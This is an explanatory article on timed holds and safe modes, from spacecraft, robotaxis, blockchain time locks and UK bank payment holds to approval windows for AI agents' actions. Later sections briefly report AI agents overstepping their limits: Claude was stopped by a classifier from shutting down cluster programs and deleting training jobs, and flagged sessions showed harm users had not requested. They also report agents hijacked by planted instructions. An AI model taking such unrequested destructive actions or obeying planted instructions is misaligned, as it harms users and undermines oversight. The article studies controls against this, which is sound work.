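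How much scientific data a mission loses to a safe mode depends heavily on timing. In October 2016, Juno entered safe mode about 13 hours before a close pass of Jupiter. It was back to normal within a week, but it had missed the chance to collect data during that pass, and the next one was in December.

### When stopping would lose the mission

New Horizons entered safe mode on July 4, 2015, ten days before it reached Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way. The spacecraft resumed work on July 7, having lost 30 of the 496 observations planned for the flyby period. A three-day recovery on the day of the flyby would have lost most of the science. To avoid that, engineers had replaced safe mode for the nine days around the flyby with a setting in which the software would handle a fault as well as it could and rejoin the schedule.

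The same reasoning applies to a burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit around a planet. Hayden and Tumer call this a critical event, one that must succeed for the mission to meet its goals. If safe mode stops the engine, the spacecraft flies past the planet, which may be as bad as the failure safe mode was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore disable most of the monitors during the burn, or have a backup computer continue it. NEAR could recover from an aborted burn because it was approaching Eros slowly enough to try again.

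Some spacecraft run their engines for too long to go without safe mode during that time. In *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, Pujari (2018) points out that electric engines are so weak that they may have to thrust for weeks or months at a time. Each safe-mode entry interrupts the thrust and can delay arrival, so designers allow spare time and propellant.

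Checks before an irreversible step matter more when a spacecraft has no safe mode to fall back on. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The jolt of the legs unfolding had produced a false touchdown signal, which lasted long enough to pass a test requiring two readings in a row. The software stored that result and acted on it later in the descent. Hayden and Tumer note that a check against the altimeter could have prevented the shutdown.

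### The robotaxi that pulled over

The closest thing to a safe mode in a driverless car is a minimal risk condition, usually a stop at the roadside. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The table shows the sequence of events, which Koopman reconstructed from reports Cruise had commissioned.

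| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car is travelling at 18.6 mph, and its software misreads the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
| 5.8 | The software responds to a slipping wheel by slowing the car |
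| 8.8 | The car stops again, after about 20 feet |

The woman survived with serious injuries. Without the slipping wheel, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The car waited a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving again. A ten-second hold would have given the remote staff at least five seconds while the car was still stopped. They had already seen and heard enough to know that it had hit someone. An approval gate would have been even safer, because the car would have stayed stopped if they were slow to respond.

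Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to move its cars quickly, and argues that a brief wait for remote staff is justified after a collision regardless of such pressure. A car stopped in a fast lane may cause a second crash, but the speed limit here was 25 mph, and the software had not determined where the pedestrian was. A hold after a collision keeps the car still, whereas Uber's one-second hold in Tempe delayed braking and kept the car moving toward a person.

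Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company described the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary" after certain collisions. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The state said it did so partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the next morning. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

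### The night the signals went dark

Two years after a Cruise car moved when it should have waited for staff, Waymo's cars were left waiting for staff who could not answer quickly enough. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put many traffic signals out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car then stays where it is until someone answers.

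Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more while registered as unable to proceed without help. In more than 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

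These figures show that most crossings worked, but they count a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologized at a March 2026 hearing but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way, and a fire crew that found another Waymo blocking the street to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about the blocked fire engine. SFMTA warns that the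 effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, and that busy staff probably recorded only some of the incidents.

### How a backlog grows

If requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the backlog grows by the difference every minute. Suppose that a company's staff can answer 15 requests a minute and normally receive 3. A blackout raises the number to 20. (All these numbers are invented.)

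backlog growth = 20 − 15 = 5 cars per minute

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 10 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 20 minutes |

In practice the backlog grows more slowly over time, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If the 20 requests a minute come from a fleet of 800, the backlog levels off at 200 cars, when the 600 still moving send only the 15 requests a minute that staff can clear. For the rest of the blackout, a quarter of the fleet is stopped at any moment. Once the signals come back and requests fall to 3 a minute, staff need about 17 more minutes to clear the backlog.

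A small change in load makes a large difference near the limit. At 14 requests a minute, the same staff would keep up, with only short queues. A company that can cut requests by a third during a blackout may therefore not need more staff.

Stopped cars can also lengthen the queue by blocking other cars, which then need help too, and a crowded junction takes longer to assess than an empty one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening. Answering requests in the order they arrive may help little in such a jam, because the car at the front has to move first. Smith suspects that the industry manages these queues poorly and treats each car as independent of the rest.

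### Why a check that suits one car can fail a fleet

In the invented example, the staff could handle five times their normal load, but a blackout could still overwhelm them because it affects every car in the area at once. Similarly, a single fault on a power line can give many solar inverters the same false reading. If each car's requests were independent of the others', more than 15 would arrive in the same minute only about once in 15 years.

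The harm from waiting also grows with the number of cars. One car that waits for three minutes at a dark junction is a nuisance, but two hundred doing so all need help from the same staff, block one another and leave ambulances with fewer ways around.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Those outages did not test how the checks would work when a large outage affected several hundred cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. The company had more than 2,500 cars across several cities at the time, or about 36 for each assistant if all 70 were on duty. Waymo declined to give supervisors the actual ratio.

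Critics disagree about what failed. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. On that view, Waymo should have suspended service or added staff sooner. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

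Smith objects to the design of the car. A fully driverless car is supposed to reach a safe condition without human help. Smith says that if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in the lower category of cars that depend on a person.

This is the more serious criticism, because extra staff cannot help a car they cannot reach. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block rescuers after an earthquake. A car that can only wait for approval might then wait for hours. It needs a time limit, after which it crosses cautiously or parks out of the way.

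### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out to inform the cars there why the signals are dark, which reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also alerts staff, so they can respond earlier. At the hearing, the company described a new system for handling the most urgent problems first.

Reducing requests is a sensible remedy because a backlog depends so sharply on how many there are. The added risk depends on how often staff used to overrule the car. If they nearly always agreed with it, the check mostly added delay, but if they occasionally caught a dangerous crossing, more of those will go ahead in the next blackout.

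The marking also helps only when the cause is a power failure. On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo's cars in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, the company again paused service in the city after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Neither jam appears to have started with confirmation requests, but in both, one event stopped many cars at once.

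San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it opposed Waymo's expansion, fearing that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Staff approved the expansion in August and ruled the transit agency's objection out of scope, because another state department decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

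## Holding an AI agent's actions before they take effect

A robotaxi that waits for confirmation can block a street, but an email can usually sit in a queue for an hour without harming anyone. This makes a hold cheaper for AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out tasks by using other software. A hold on an agent's payment could work like this:

1. The agent submits the exact payment, including the amount and the account, to a separate program that has the bank login.
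2. That program puts the payment in a queue and starts a timer.
3. A person or a checking program looks at the queue and can cancel the payment.
4. When the wait ends, the program checks that the agent still has permission and that the payment still makes sense.
5. The program then makes the payment or discards it.

The agent must not have the bank login, or it could pay without using the queue. Stray pulses in the Idaho fire panel similarly bypassed the countdown and released the gas. *Airlock* (2026) compares several frameworks for building agents and finds that all the controls that can stop an action beforehand run inside the agent's own process, and none sits at the point where the action takes effect. In one framework, CrewAI, some errors in the check let the action go ahead.

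The check at the end of the wait matters because circumstances can change in the meantime. In the system that *Right to History* (2026) describes, an action that a person approves must pass all the permission checks again, in case someone has withdrawn the agent's authority. If the hold has a time limit and nobody answers, the system rejects the action. *Proactive AI* (2026) applies a similar rule to messages that an assistant has scheduled. If a user reports that an interview has been called off just as a suggestion about it comes due, the assistant has to consider both together and cancel the suggestion.

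### Can anyone undo it?

How long a hold lasts, and what happens if nobody responds, should depend on whether anyone can undo the action. The table lists the five classes in *Can You Undo It?* and the policy the paper suggests for each.

| Class | Recovery | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Reading a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
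| R2, compensable | A further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without explicit permission |

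The scheme specifies when to ask but not how long to wait. One sensible extension would be to let R0 and R1 actions run immediately, give R2 actions a veto window, and require approval for R3 and R4. A short wait after approval would also help with R4 actions by giving users a last chance to cancel them. Gmail's "undo send" similarly holds each email for up to 30 seconds.

Saving a copy of the data before an action can sometimes replace a delay. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a system that records the state of a file or database before any destructive change, so that it can reverse the change later. That doesn't work for an email or a payment to another company, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system's control.

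An agent may also build on a mistake before anyone reverses it. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an unchecked assumption in an early step carries into every later one. If an agent files 300 invoices under the wrong customer, someone can correct each record, but by then the agent may already have sent 300 reminders.

### What the tests of the classes found

*Can You Undo It?* applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs included planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The paper's system, which also tracks whether the agent has already read data it might leak, would have paused all 29 actions. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have paused 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have asked for approval 1,904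 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times.

The system's entire advantage comes from treating web page visits as possible leaks. When the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reading, it also caught only 18.

Other tests showed that a promised recovery can easily fail. Restoring a file from a saved copy removed the agent's change, but it also erased anything a colleague had added since. A more careful method kept the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph from the agent's change, and left the file unchanged if both had edited the same line. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

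The class labels are uncertain. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and agreed with 75. The review moved 67 of the rest to a less recoverable class and six to a more recoverable one. The replay also couldn't show how an agent or its user would behave after a pause, and it didn't test any length of wait.

### Time locks on blockchain contracts

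Blockchains have used timed holds on software changes for years. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and move money, and its administrators can often change it. A time lock is a separate contract that holds the administrators' powers and carries out a change only after a set delay. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, the manual for a widely used version, explains that the delay gives users time to leave if they disagree with a change.

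At the lending service Compound, token holders vote on a change for three days, and an approved change then waits another two. According to the blogger cursedid0l, in *Compound v2 proposal execution and timelock*, the wait can be from 2 to 30 days, and someone must carry out the change within 14 days after it ends. Maple, another lending service, gives separate roles to those who schedule changes and those who execute them, according to its *Governor Timelock*. Some changes to the time lock itself must also wait, which makes it harder to shorten the delay and then rush another change through.

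If a delay applies to withdrawals but not to code changes, an attacker who can change the code can remove the delay. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes how someone with upgrade rights at the payment platform UPCX rewrote a function to skip the platform's seven-day withdrawal delay and took 18.4 million tokens in one transaction.

The trading service Drift had no delay on administrative changes when thieves took about $280 million from it on April 1, 2026. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) attributes that figure to the company. BlockSec, a security firm, reports that any two of five keyholders could make such changes with immediate effect. According to QuillAudits, another security firm, Drift had moved to this arrangement only on March 27.

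Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, studied 72 security incidents at bridges, services that move tokens between blockchains. For seven thefts, they knew when a privileged change, such as a new owner or new keyholders, had taken place. Four of those thefts followed the change within an hour. An alert alone would probably have come too late, but a mandatory delay would have given defenders time to use an emergency stop. Their scoring system gives top marks to a 48-hour delay on upgrades, though they acknowledge that this cut-off is their own judgment.

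They also recommend limiting how much money can leave before anyone reacts:

maximum loss = starting allowance + refill rate × time until the stop

If an allowance of $1 million refills at $1 million a day, a thief who is stopped after one hour could take at most about $1.04 million, provided the thief cannot remove the limit. An AI agent that makes payments could have the same kind of limit, which would work even if nobody were watching the queue.

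Time locks are far from universal. Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, studied 129 rollups, which process transactions in batches outside a main blockchain, and found that about 86 percent allowed immediate upgrades without giving users time to withdraw first.

A time lock also delays repairs. In September 2021, Compound's token holders unanimously approved an update that contained a bug. The waiting period did not expose the bug, and once the update took effect, the service began paying some users far too many tokens. crypto.news' *DeFi Platform Compound Mistakenly Pays Out Millions in COMP After Upgrade* quotes Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, explaining that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change took seven days. Leshner initially estimated that Compound could lose at most 280,000 tokens, then worth about $83 million.

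### Banks that hold suspicious payments

UK banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 30, 2024, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) have let them hold it longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The extension is up to three business days, so a payment ordered on a Friday can wait until the end of the following Thursday. The law firm CMS's summary, *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, instead describes the extension as up to 72 hours.

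The bank may use the delay only to make enquiries, and must tell the payer about it, the reason for it and anything they need to do. The UK financial regulator's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FCA, 2024) also allows banks to try to talk the customer out of paying. Firms had pointed out that someone who trusts a fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. A minister quoted in MoneyAge's *Banks given new powers to tackle threat of fraud* hoped the extra time would break the "spell" scammers cast.

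Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they still suspected fraud when the delay ended but had learned nothing new. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change a bank's grounds for refusing a payment. The bank therefore has to make the payment unless the ordinary rules let it refuse.

The government expected fraud checks to flag 0.04 to 0.24 percent of payments, or 2.7 to 16.4 million, according to RPC's opinion *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). RPC, the committee that reviews the government's cost estimates, rated the plan for monitoring the rule's effects as weak.

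It is still hard to tell how well the rule works. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports an independent finding that the UK's policies on payment scams had reduced losses. But banks also had to start reimbursing most scam victims in October 2024, so it is unclear how much of the reduction, if any, came from the holds. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counts losses differently and reported a 19 percent rise in this kind of fraud in 2025.

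Customers also complain about blocked payments in general. Payment Expert's *Locked out* (2026) reports a survey by a cryptocurrency trade group, which found that UK banks blocked or delayed about 40 percent of cryptocurrency transactions. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6031899* concerns a man whose bank repeatedly blocked a payment of about £500 to a tradesperson. The bank had some reason for suspicion, because the official register listed their company as dissolved. Neither example shows how often banks use the 2024 rule.

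A bank that holds a payment must refund any interest and charges the delay causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. Businesses that start payments on a customer's behalf also told the FCA that a shop may assume a delayed payment has failed and keep the goods, only for the money to arrive days later.

### Approving without reading

The most serious objection to human checks on AI agents is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

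The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action instead of a person, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

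Combining the testers with the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent. A ten-minute hold would not improve on that if the same people still clicked without reading.

Anthropic sells the product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups of users could explain part of the gap.

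One remedy is to ask people less often and about bigger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them but only 3 percent of individual requests. Some probably rejected a plan because they wanted a different approach rather than because they saw a danger, but they had at least read it. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own code but still reviews each action that affects other teams.

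### How short waits add up

The harmless runs in *Can You Undo It?* averaged about seven actions each, and the system would have asked for approval 1.57 times per run. A ten-minute hold on every action would add about 72 minutes to a run, while holding only the actions that needed approval would add about 16 minutes.

These were short tasks. If an agent took 500 actions on a longer job, the same share needed a hold, and the agent stopped for each one, the waits would total about 18 hours. If the agent can do other work while actions wait, many of the holds will overlap. It could even do the whole job on a private copy and wait ten minutes once before releasing the result. But when an agent works ahead, cancelling an early action may invalidate everything built on it.

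Some evidence suggests that approval requests slow people down. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode submitted about 25 percent more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). Approval requests may not account for the whole difference, because faster teams may have been more likely to adopt auto mode.

*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 90 systems in which people and software analyse data together. It lists a fixed delay as one option for timing an agent's actions, alongside a calculated delay and a wait for another agent's acknowledgement. But nobody appears to have published measurements of how a fixed delay changes an AI agent's error rate or the time it needs to finish a task, so choosing between 30 seconds and ten minutes is currently a guess. A developer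 could compare delays by randomly assigning holds of different lengths, as doctors did with defibrillators, and counting how many bad actions people cancel.

### Defences that cannot wait

An agent that protects a computer network may have to act before a person can read its request. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes a $50 million blockchain theft that began at 3:46 p.m. Defenders contained it at 5:40 p.m., and a one-hour hold on their response could have made the losses much larger.

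Blockchain services often let a small group pause the service at once, while other changes still have to wait. An AI agent could have a similar exemption from the delay for protective steps that are easy to reverse, such as blocking one account. The exemption has to be narrow, because stopping something can also be destructive. Anthropic reports that auto mode prevented Claude from shutting down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and from deleting AI training jobs that were using hundreds of processors.

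An emergency power also has to be available when someone needs it. At Balancer, a trading service, the power to pause some pools of money had expired before an attack, so nobody could stop the theft from those pools.

### Actions that outlast the agent

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has already started. In A2A, a standard for communication between agents, an operator can ask to cancel a task, but "success is not guaranteed", according to A2A documentation quoted in *Airlock*. In Microsoft's AutoGen framework, some tools run to completion even after a cancellation.

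*Nexus* (2026) tested cancellation on a task that added twelve entries to a record one at a time. The researchers cancelled the task after the third entry. Programs that checked for a cancellation before each entry stopped without adding the other nine. The system could not stop a program that never checked.

Pending actions are easier to stop if they wait in a queue outside the agent, but only if the stop command also reaches the queue. The command should block new actions, cancel waiting ones, and list any that have already started. Otherwise an operator could shut down a faulty agent at noon and find that its payments went out at one o'clock. An expiry time adds some protection, because an action that nobody releases eventually lapses.

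### What laws and products provide

AI laws deal more with stopping a system than with delaying its actions. The EU's AI Act calls for human overseers of high-risk systems to be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally forbids acting on a match until two people have confirmed it. This approval step has no minimum time, so both could confirm within seconds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. No AI law or major bill appears to set a minimum wait before an agent's action takes effect.

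Agent products mostly check actions immediately. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, allows or blocks each action without a set wait. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A2A, AutoGen and CrewAI variously offer cancellation, approval and time limits, but *Airlock* lists no timed hold for any of them. The hold in *Right to History* can have a deadline, but no response by then counts as a refusal.

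Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Records of what an agent had done were clearly visible in 37, but only 6 made clear at what point a person or a rule could stop it. Some products may have controls that their makers don't describe. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a check after a payment or a message comes too late. A developer who wants a ten-minute veto window before either one will probably have to build it.
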